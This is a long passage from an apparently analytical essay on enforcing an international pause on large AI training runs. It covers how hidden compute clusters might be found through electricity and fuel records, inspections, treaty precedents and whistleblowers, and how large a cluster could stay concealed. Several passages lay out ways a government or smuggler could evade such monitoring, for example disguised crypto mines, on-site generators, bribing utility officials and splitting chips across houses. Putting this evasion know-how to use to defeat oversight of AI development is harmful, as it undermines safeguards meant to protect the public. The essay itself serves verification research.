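Detection can also fail more simply, through bribery. Investigators say a cryptocurrency miner in Russia's Vladimir region secretly used a million kilowatt-hours of electricity. They allege that the deputy head of the district's electricity network discovered this but took monthly bribes to ignore it from September 2025 to July 2026 (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Владимирский майнер тайно похитил 1 миллион киловатт электричества*). The alleged bribes totaled 235,000 rubles, less than 3% of the damage. The same electricity could have powered a run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the charges are true, the official hid a theft that the meters had revealed, so an inspectorate would also need someone outside the local utility to check the data.

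### Lawful mines and the problem of false alarms

Many lawful sites would look like hidden clusters in the records. The EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mining facilities in the United States and estimated that 101 of them had a combined maximum load of 10,275 megawatts. The average is about 100 megawatts per site, as much as 100,000 H100s would draw. The agency compiled its list from news articles, company reports and similar sources, and had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. Smaller mines are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers, and their owners can move the machines in containers when they find cheaper power.

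A lawful mine could also hide an AI cluster well, because the owner could replace the mining machines with AI chips without using any more power. Some American mining companies, including CleanSpark and MARA, are openly converting their grid connections for AI data centers. Steady power use when electricity prices rise might reveal a hidden cluster, since miners often cut their load at those times and someone rushing to finish a training run would prefer not to. But a cheater could cut their load too, and would lose only a few hours of computing at a time.

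Better records would help, but the United States has only begun to collect them. The EIA planned a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency mines in 2024 and later discontinued it. In March 2026 it announced a voluntary pilot survey of 196 companies with data centers in three regions, asking each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The agency plans to make a later survey mandatory, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* explains that the EIA can already legally require information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption", even when the figures are in private contracts with utilities.

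Even with good records, inspectors would face the same problem of false alarms as they do with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 100 kilowatts. Suppose inspectors screen 30,000 sites for one hidden cluster. The screen has a 90% chance of flagging the cluster and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites:

false alarms = 29,999 × 0.01 ≈ 300

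chance that a flagged site is the cluster = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 300) ≈ 0.3%

A flagged site picked at random would almost certainly be a legitimate business. Suppose inspectors also check whether each flagged company's sales and accounts explain its electricity use. Suppose too that this check flags 80% of hidden clusters and 5% of innocent sites, and that its errors are independent of the first screen's.

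| Sites that inspectors keep on the list | Innocent sites left | Chance the cluster is on the list | Chance that any one listed site is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by electricity use | 300 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Flagged by both checks | 15 | 72% | 4.6% |

Inspectors can visit 15 sites in a few weeks, but the shorter list raises the chance of missing the cluster from 10% to 28%. With enough staff, inspectors could visit the 15 first and then the other 285.

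The second check helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and overhead images as independent, but they may not be, since a cold store has both a steady load and large chillers. If half of the 300 innocent sites had suspicious cooling equipment, checking photographs would leave 150 on the list. Thermal images add even less, because the heat comes from electricity the meter has already recorded. Chip sales records, customs data or a tip from an employee would be better second checks.

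The number of sites to screen also grows quickly as clusters shrink. The 30,000 figure counts only known data centers, but a load of 100 kilowatts would also fit millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. If inspectors screened two million customers with the same 1% error rate, they would get 20,000 false alarms, and 1,000 would remain after the second check.

### Private generation

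A cluster with its own generators never appears in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to hide a cluster of any size. Generating power on site may also become less suspicious, because the Trump administration is encouraging companies to do it, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group.

However, generators need fuel, which someone has to deliver. A good diesel generator produces about four kilowatt-hours per liter. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts would burn 60,000 liters a day, or two large tanker loads. A cluster of 1,000 would need a tanker every five days. Gas turbines don't need trucks, but they usually need a pipeline, where the gas company will meter the supply. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying one megawatt around the clock would take many batteries and roughly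 five megawatts of panels, which cover several hectares.

Larger generators often need permits too, and neighbors notice when an operator doesn't have them, as residents of Memphis did with xAI's turbines. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI, alleging that it was running gas turbines at a data center in Mississippi without a permit, according to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. Permits and complaints would be less useful for finding a cluster that a government was hiding for itself, since it could classify the permits and ignore the neighbors. The turbines would still be visible from above unless the government put them indoors.

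Wasil and colleagues warn that a cheater could put a data center inside a power plant, where large flows of electricity and heat are normal. Inspectors might catch this with records like those in the US, where power plants report to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) how much electricity they generate and how much they use on site. At five small plants where cryptocurrency miners had set up, generation rose sharply from 2021, and so did the share used on site. The EIA had learned about these miners from press articles and company reports, not from the plants' data, but an inspector could search that data for any plant whose own consumption had jumped.

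On December 2, 2026, Iran's parliament approved an article of a bill that would extend its law to cover gas and other fuel as well as electricity used for unlicensed mining, according to the Russian agency Prime. Offenders would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy. Treating fuel and electricity alike would also be useful in a compute pause, because an authority that collects only electricity data would miss clusters powered by their own gas turbines.

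Fuel records fail to reveal clusters below about the same size as the other detection methods do. Powering 80 H100s with diesel would take around 480 liters a day, so one tanker load would last two months. A farm or a remote hotel could use that much without surprising its supplier.

### Privacy and bulk searches

Electricity data reveals private details about people who have done nothing wrong. Hourly readings can show when someone sleeps, showers or leaves home, as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in a case in Sacramento, California. Several times a year, police there asked the local utility to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy users who might be growing cannabis illegally. The utility gave police more than 33,000 tips over about a decade.

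Many heavy users had innocent reasons. The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use, yet the threshold for suspicion kept falling from its 2014 level of 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month (Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025)). Sheriff's deputies went to customer Alfonso Nguyen's home, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search. He uses extra power partly because he charges an electric wheelchair, Reason reports. EFF's *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022) also alleges that police used the lists to target Asian customers.

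In November 2025, EFF announced that a court had found the program illegal. By EFF's reading, California utilities can't give customers' data to the police without evidence supporting suspicion of a particular crime (Slashdot's *Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program in Sacramento* (2025)). A search for hidden clusters would have trouble meeting that standard because it aims to find suspects nobody has identified yet. The authority would probably need a law requiring large electricity users to register and explain their consumption, to avoid treating every customer as a potential suspect.

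Such a law could exempt almost all households. A cluster of 80 H100s uses about 58,000 kilowatt-hours a month, eight times the Sacramento utility's 2014 threshold. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow a far higher cutoff, affecting mainly large industrial customers. The utility could screen customers itself and pass on a name only when a second piece of evidence supported the suspicion, which would also remove most false alarms. Someone could still stay below the cutoff by dividing the 80 chips among a dozen houses, but they would have to train over slow links, and neighbors at any of the houses might notice the noise.

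## Inspections and searches on the ground

Satellite images, electricity records and sales data can identify buildings that might hold AI chips, but someone has to go inside to find out whether they do. Scher and colleagues point out that a data center is easy to recognize from the inside, but it can be much harder to get in before the owner removes the chips, especially if the cluster is small. The 80 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year fit in ten servers, which two people with a van could remove in an evening. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, which would take a convoy of trucks to move.

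### Police searches and regulatory inspections

Most searches under a pause would probably be domestic, carried out by a country's own officials. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment normally requires police to get a warrant first, by convincing a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime at a particular address. American courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, but electricity records alone would probably not be enough. In the earlier worked example, a site that two separate checks had flagged still had less than a 5% chance of being the hidden cluster. Police would need something more specific, such as a delivery record for missing chips or a former employee who had seen the racks.

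The Supreme Court has also limited how police can collect such evidence. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his Oregon home, so they pointed a thermal camera at it from a car across the street. The garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. The agents used this, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. The Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search and needed its own warrant. The agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

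The *Kyllo* ruling protects homes, but most hidden clusters would be in commercial buildings. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from the air without a warrant, after Dow had refused a second inspection on the ground. By similar reasoning, authorities could probably take thermal images of a warehouse without a warrant. Someone who divided 80 chips among a dozen houses would have better legal protection, but it might not last. The *Kyllo* rule depends on thermal cameras being uncommon, and a commercial satellite company already sells thermal images.

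Regulatory inspections are a better legal basis for a broad search. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), American inspectors have been able to get an administrative warrant without evidence against the particular building, if they choose sites under a reasonable and neutral plan. Congress could make every large electricity user, such as a cold store, subject to inspection. Officials could then work through the list in random order without claiming that any particular site was probably breaking the law.

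American inspectors don't need a warrant to search businesses in some closely regulated industries. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Declared data centers might qualify if a pause law regulated them tightly enough, but ordinary warehouses almost certainly wouldn't.

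A pause law could also require anyone with AI chips above the declaration threshold to answer the government's questions and admit international inspectors. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires this of companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

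In China, by contrast, police don't need a judge's permission to search a building. Officers normally have to show a search warrant, but the head of a county-level police agency can approve it. The Chinese government could therefore search a hundred suspect buildings in one night much more easily than the US government could. That speed would help against a smuggler hiding chips from the Chinese government. It wouldn't help if the government owned the cluster, because its police wouldn't look. American police probably wouldn't search a secret American project either.

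Police also need the power to stop a cluster as soon as they find it. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in under three days, so waiting for a full court hearing could defeat the purpose of the search. The law could let officers shut the cluster down at once and give the owner a hearing within days. The government could afford to compensate owners for mistakes. If an H100 costs $35,000 and lasts four years, wrongly shutting down 10,000 of them for a week would waste about $1.7 million. Prosecutors would also want a law that makes undeclared possession grounds for forfeiture. Otherwise, they might have to return the hardware whenever they couldn't prove what it had been used for.

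### What other treaties allow

Foreign inspectors can enter only if the host government has agreed to let them in. Treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons provide three kinds of access: routine visits to declared sites, challenge inspections of suspected sites, and a continuous presence at the most important sites.

Routine visits alone would be far too infrequent for data centers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, made five routine inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at sites that make ordinary organic chemicals, a category in which 66 British organizations had filed declarations. At that rate, inspectors would visit each organization about once every 22 years. Unlike a chemical plant, which will still be there decades later, a training run may take only weeks.

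Declared data centers need inspectors or instruments on site at all times, as the MIRI draft requires. Wasil and colleagues note that START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. That is a good precedent for monitoring declared data centers, but it doesn't help inspectors find hidden ones.

Challenge inspections are meant for unknown sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. After the inspectors arrive in the country, the host has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. Until then, they can check most departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. This would be a serious loophole for a compute pause, since 80 H100s removed from their servers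 would fit in a private car.

No government had ever requested a challenge inspection by mid-2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That still appears to be true. A later progress report from the OPCW (2026) describes a visit to Syria, but inspectors arranged it with the Syrian government under a different procedure. Under the convention, the organization's staff can't start an investigation without a request, as its director-general reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW (2025)).

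Governments hesitate to request challenge inspections because a formal accusation is a diplomatic confrontation, may expose the spy or satellite that produced the lead, and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested one in April 2018 instead of joining airstrikes a week after a chemical attack in Douma. Countries have preferred less formal missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and elsewhere.

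Even if a member did request a challenge inspection, paperwork could slow it down. In May 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 51 of its 193 members still hadn't told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 20 hadn't supplied usable visa information. The precedent shows that nearly every government will agree to short-notice inspections of undeclared sites, but it provides no evidence that governments will request them or admit the inspectors.

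The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had mixed results when trying to inspect suspected sites. In 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The refusal was still a warning to other governments, years before the test, that something was wrong.

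After failures in North Korea and Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt to give inspectors wider access. It usually requires 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site that inspectors are already visiting. In 2003, Iran kept the agency from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months while it renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. A compute inspector couldn't count on finding such traces. If an owner removes the chips and wipes the storage, the building may contain only empty racks, heavy cables and more cooling than an ordinary building needs. These would be good reasons to look for the chips elsewhere, but they wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

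New START, the most recent nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, is a better model for counting hardware at declared sites. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, during which it could count the warheads on a particular missile. The inspections worked for about nine years but stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Data center inspections could stop for similar reasons, which would be much more dangerous if the chips kept running.

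| Inspection | Who can formally block it | Notice or delay before entry | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | Up to about five days | None |
| IAEA access under the Additional Protocol | Nobody, but a host may refuse | Usually 24 hours | None |
| New START inspection of a declared base | Nobody, but a host may refuse | Short notice | 18 per side |
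| MIRI draft's challenge inspection | Any member of its Executive Council | Up to 24 hours after approval | 20 per country |

The MIRI draft improves on the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search all people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. But its approval rule is much worse, because the draft's Executive Council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto any inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say challenge inspections would reassure rivals, but the veto would let the two rivals with the most reason to suspect each other block them. It would be better to copy the convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it.

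The limit of 20 inspections a year is less of a problem if inspectors have good leads. In the earlier example, they could visit all 15 innocent sites that remained on the list after both checks and have five visits left. If they had only electricity records, they would need 15 years to visit the 300 sites on the longer list.

### What inspectors do inside

Inspectors should secure the exits first, then disconnect the site from outside networks so that nobody can erase its storage remotely. They shouldn't cut the power immediately, because that would erase the chips' working memory. If the chips are running, inspectors should make the operator pause the job and save a copy of the model and its training records. They also have to look for copies of the model that have already left the site. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 gigabytes at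 two bytes per parameter and would fit on a memory stick, so seizing the chips after a training run has finished may come too late.

The inspectors can then compare the building with its floor plan. Suppose the building measures 60 by 40 meters from outside, or 2,400 square meters. The rooms on the plan add up to 2,150 and the walls take up another 100, which leaves 150 square meters unexplained. At the density of the earlier example, in which 10,000 H100s fit in 2,000 square meters, a concealed room could hold 750 H100s, almost enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. Inspectors should also follow the thickest power cables and cooling pipes, because a hidden cluster would need both.

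Next, inspectors count the chips and check that they are real. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors match each chip's identifier with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. They also suggest examining activity logs, if the agreement requires chips to keep them, but warn that an operator could falsify them. At a declared site, inspectors can test a random sample, as they would when checking the register. At a suspected site, they should open every server, because the number of chips determines how quickly the owner could have broken the limit.

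Power measurements can reveal chips that the count missed. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts, and cooling adds 20%, the site should use 12 megawatts. A main meter accurate to 1% could be off by 120 kilowatts, enough to run and cool 100 hidden H100s. Measuring each circuit separately is much better, since that much power going to a supposedly empty storeroom would be obvious. The operator could switch hidden chips off during the visit, so inspectors should also compare the readings with those from several earlier months.

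The cooling system provides a separate check on the electricity meter:

heat removed in watts = water flow in kilograms per second × 4,186 × temperature rise in °C

If 240 kilograms of water flow through the cooling system every second and warm by 10 degrees, the water is carrying away about 10 megawatts of heat. If the measurement shows 11 megawatts and the operator has declared only 10, something else in the building is producing heat. This measurement also has errors, so it is more useful for finding a thousand extra chips than for finding 80.

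### Seizing hardware and keeping a site closed

Inspectors can remove a small cluster in a truck, but a large one may have to stay where it is for weeks. They can quickly limit what it can do by taking out the fast network equipment. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 algorithms. Chips with only slow links could still serve customers but would be far less useful for training. This works only if inspectors stay to make sure nobody reinstalls the equipment, and it would be less reliable if researchers found better ways to train over slow connections.

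When inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors keep verifying that they are off. Inspectors could disconnect the main power supply, put numbered seals on the breakers and server racks, and install a meter and cameras that report continuously. Each IAEA seal has a unique identifier and shows whether someone has opened it, but an inspector has to look at it to find out. Monthly visits would be too infrequent for a site with 10,000 H100s, which could break the limit and shut down again within three days.

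The building would still need some electricity for lights, pumps and fire alarms. Inspectors could replace the main connection with one that physically can't supply more than 20 kilowatts. At most 20 H100s could run on that, even if no power went to cooling, and they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would also have to watch for generators and fuel deliveries.

Seals and cameras can't keep a site closed if a government decides to reopen it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. Other countries knew almost immediately, but North Korea kept the site. Removing the chips or destroying them under supervision would give much stronger assurance. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying all existing chips because they think monitoring can work and want to preserve the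 benefits of permitted AI. That is reasonable for a cooperative country, but chips from a site where a country has already been caught cheating should probably be taken abroad or destroyed.

### Protecting secrets during a visit

Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the host hides unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off and cover computers, and restrict inspectors to a random selection of rooms. The computer rules make sense in a chemical plant, where computers are incidental, but in a suspected data center they would hide what inspectors came to see, so a compute agreement would need its own rules.

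Choosing rooms at random also works poorly when the evidence may be in a single room. If a building has 20 rooms and inspectors choose five, they have only a 25% chance of choosing the one with the cluster. The host could instead let inspectors measure the power and cooling that go into any room it wants to keep closed. A room that never draws more than five kilowatts can't contain 80 running H100s, but the chips could be there switched off, so the meter would have to stay after the inspectors left.

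In rooms that contain chips, inspectors need to know how many chips there are, what type they are, and whether they are being used to train a large model. Inspectors don't need to read the training data or copy the model. Cloud customers' files could stay encrypted, and inspectors could use test equipment that both sides had examined beforehand. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would report only information relevant to the agreement, and both the host and the accuser would approve the team. A host could abuse this power by rejecting every competent candidate, so the two sides should agree on a list of inspectors long before an inspection is needed.

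### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Inspectors can often learn more from a technician than from satellite images, because an employee can give them an address, a chip count and the date of the next shipment. Large projects are vulnerable to such reports because they need many people, including electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers as well as AI researchers. Small chances of exposure accumulate across these people, as they do across spot checks of the register. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, one with 20 people has an 18% chance, and one with three has a 3% chance. A cluster of 80 H100s might need only three people. The calculation also overstates the chance of exposing large projects, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them closely and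 tell most of them as little as possible.

Secret weapons programs can run for many years before an insider exposes them. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s to run a secret biological weapons program, and the first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989. If 5,000 people worked there for 15 years, that was one such defection in 75,000 person-years, far below 1% a year. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician in Israel's nuclear weapons program, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it. The program was already decades old. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

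Insiders have also revealed things that inspectors missed during years of work in a country. UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of weapons documents. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2016 its declared program appeared to be gone. SIPRI, an arms control institute in Stockholm, reports that investigators later found Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In August 2025, after the Assad government fell, some of its former weapons experts told the OPCW about undeclared items at another location.

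Those items also show how long it can take to act on a tip. Inspectors and the new Syrian government postponed the visit because of poor security, and it went ahead only after Syria sent the necessary safety information in January 2026. About 200 H100s could have performed 10^24 FLOP in those five months. In March, the Security Council heard that regional conflict had put further visits on hold, though inspectors were still interviewing people and reading documents (Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)).

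These cases can't provide a reliable success rate, because nobody can count the programs that stayed secret. But they show that insiders sometimes reveal what inspectors have missed, usually after years and sometimes only after a regime has collapsed. That is too slow to rely on for stopping a training run. Fear of exposure might still deter a government from starting a project, and AI researchers may be more willing than weapons scientists to report one if they believe it could kill everyone, including themselves.

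Money could encourage people to come forward sooner. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people shared $83 million for exposing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. If a pause drove the price of 80 smuggled H100s up to $14 million, a reward at the same rates would be $1.4 million to $4.2 million, which would compete well with a bribe to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues worry that governments may see such payments as rewarding disloyalty.

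Whistleblowers in a hostile country would need protection even more than money. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation, offer asylum to them and their families, and help them travel safely. It cites a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. But asylum helps only people who can reach a border or an embassy, and a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors.

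Regular interviews would reduce that problem because inspectors would speak to everyone, so a person with something to report wouldn't have to approach them first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. If two interviewers spent half a day with each researcher once a year, this would take only about 23 full-time staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews fairly simple to set up but aren't sure how well they would work, because that depends on how well people can lie.

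The interviews also have to be private. The MIRI draft would let the researcher's own government oversee them to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. That would protect honest researchers from harassment, but few people would expose a secret government project with an official sitting beside them. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists refused to talk without a government witness or a tape recorder. An independent lawyer from an approved list would be a better observer.

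### Objections from governments and armed forces

The strongest objection to international inspections is that an adversary could use them to spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A Chinese general could cite that case to keep American inspectors out of a military computing center, and an American general would have similar worries about Chinese inspectors. Managed access and inspectors from neutral countries would reduce the risk, but no procedure can guarantee that inspectors learn only what they came to check.

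The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, the law also requires the government to get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A compute agreement with the same exceptions would be weakest at military and intelligence sites.

One response to a refused inspection is to treat the refusal as evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. A clear rule could also make refusals stronger evidence, because honest governments would refuse less often. Suppose a site has a 5% chance of hiding a cluster and that cheats refuse entry 90% of the time. If honest governments also refuse 20% of the time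 to protect other secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden cluster to only 19%. If a clear rule and good managed access persuade them to refuse just 2% of the time, a refusal raises it to 70%.

Governments also object that inspections violate their sovereignty. The usual reply is that they can consent to inspections in exchange for inspecting their rivals, as Washington and Moscow did for decades. Wasil and colleagues expect governments' willingness to do this to depend on how much they distrust one another and how dangerous they think AI is. Those conditions may conflict, because a government with strong reasons to inspect a rival will often distrust that rival's inspectors. Military sites are therefore likely to be the hardest part of any negotiation. A government that won't admit foreign inspectors to a military site could at least let them install a sealed power meter outside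 the fence, which would reveal a cluster of 10,000 chips if the site normally uses little electricity.

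## How large a cluster could stay hidden, and what would deter one

A government running a hidden cluster has to keep satellite images, electricity records, chip sales records and its own staff from exposing it. Any one of these could easily fail to expose the cluster. All four failing is less likely, but how much less likely depends on whether they tend to fail on the same clusters.

### Combining the methods

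If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a cluster is:

combined chance = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Each p is the chance that one method finds the cluster on its own. Suppose satellite images have a 50% chance, electricity records 30% and informants 20%. The chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often any of the methods finds an AI cluster that a government is trying to hide.

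The true figure is probably lower, because the methods share blind spots. A government careful enough to disguise a building will probably also falsify the meter readings and choose its staff carefully. The table gives each method the same average chance of detection as before, but assumes that half of hidden clusters have careless owners and half have careful ones.

| Owner | Satellite images | Electricity records | Informants | At least one method |
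|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 50% | 35% | 97% |
| Careful | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The average falls from 72% to 60%, and the chance of finding the careful owner's cluster is only 23%. The 23% matters most, because a state with a serious project would be careful. If the weaker methods found only clusters that satellites had already found, the combined chance would stay at 50%.

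As with false alarms, inspectors gain most from combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as satellite images and a foreign chipmaker's sales records.

### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the "enforcement breaking point" of each method, the threshold at which it stops working. They find that data centers whose owners don't try to hide them are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, primarily by satellite, and that detection gets much worse below that size. If owners do try to hide them, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 and ineffective against one of 10,000.

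Both numbers are uncertain. The lower one rests on the single satellite classifier described earlier, and the upper one is a judgment not based on any experiment. "Cannot be ruled out" doesn't mean likely, and Koopmanschap and Barten say concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult.

Sales records also put a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. If about a million chips remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of the records, the largest hidden cluster can't have many more than a million. This holds only if nobody has diverted chips that appear to have a known owner, which smugglers have allegedly done. The figure also describes the stock of chips at the end of 2025, and that stock is growing fast. But the ceiling is a useful check because it doesn't depend on finding any buildings. If better records cut the number of unexplained chips to 50,000, the ceiling would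 fall to about 50,000, even if satellites never improved.

### The covert project in AI 2040

The most detailed public estimate of a hidden project's size comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario has the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by diverting chips before the deal begins. This assumes that China starts a year in advance and runs the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation.

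People cite several different figures from this model. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Readers have also quoted a median estimate of 1.5 million. The table puts all these figures on the same scale.

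| Figure | Share of the world's compute | H100-equivalents, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the estimated range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the estimated range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips left after tracing 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The figures are consistent if 98.5% is a cautious estimate that roughly matches the high end of the range. The scenario's project is smaller than the median, possibly because the median doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the diversion.

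Astral Codex Ten also says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in audited data centers. That doesn't follow, because the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute, not China's. If China owned 10% of the world's chips, or 20 million, 2.8 million hidden ones would be 14% of its stock, and American inspectors would be auditing only about 86%.

The scenario is more optimistic about tracing than Koopmanschap and Barten are. Their ceiling of a million hidden chips out of 20 million is 5%, more than three times the largest share that the supplement leaves hidden. The difference makes some sense, because Koopmanschap and Barten start from public data, while the supplement assumes two governments that can demand customer records. But even a small percentage of 200 million chips is a lot, and the scenario's hidden project is five times larger than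 the biggest one that Koopmanschap and Barten specifically warn about. Starting the deal sooner would help, because 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 was only about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

The authors expect detection to take years. They say that by 2040, eleven years after the deal, they would be very confident that no covert project existed, because of reliable lie detectors and privacy-preserving ways to verify what AI systems are doing. Neither technology is ready for this today. Even without them, the authors think somebody would very likely have found a project of that size by then, though they are less sure. An independent 20% chance of finding the project each year would add up to an 89% chance over ten years. The same caution about shared blind spots applies to this figure, because a project that survives its first five years has probably solved whatever problem would have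 exposed it.

In *Plan A*, a post about further research published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) describes the covert-project model as a best guess. Members of the team had different intuitions while writing it and remain substantially uncertain. He also thinks further work could easily improve it. That seems right, since most of the inputs are questions about customs records, staffing and intelligence that specialists could answer better than forecasters.

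### What clusters of these sizes could train

The training-time formula from the first section converts these sizes into training runs, again at 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | almost 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | about 290 days |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 58 days |
| 3 million | 3.8 × 10^28 | about 10 days |

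Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do about twice that much computation in a year, and one of 500,000 chips could match GPT-5's training compute in about four days. A cluster of any size in the table would break the limits in the MIRI draft and the Pause Button plan within weeks, but only the three largest could break a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year.

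Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. If each chip is about half as fast as an H100, he was asking for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the largest concealed cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible. Liang had a reason to choose a large number, because he was explaining a shortage to investors. Still, his figure suggests that a concealed cluster of that size could have trained something close to a frontier model in 2026.

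These times also show why an annual chance of detection can mislead. If investigators had a 72% chance of finding a cluster in a year, spread evenly over the year, their chance of finding it within 58 days would be only about 18%. A hidden cluster of 500,000 chips, which would need those 58 days for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, could therefore finish undetected about four times out of five. Investigators would still be likely to find it later, but only after the model had been trained and copied.

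### How falling compute needs shrink the target

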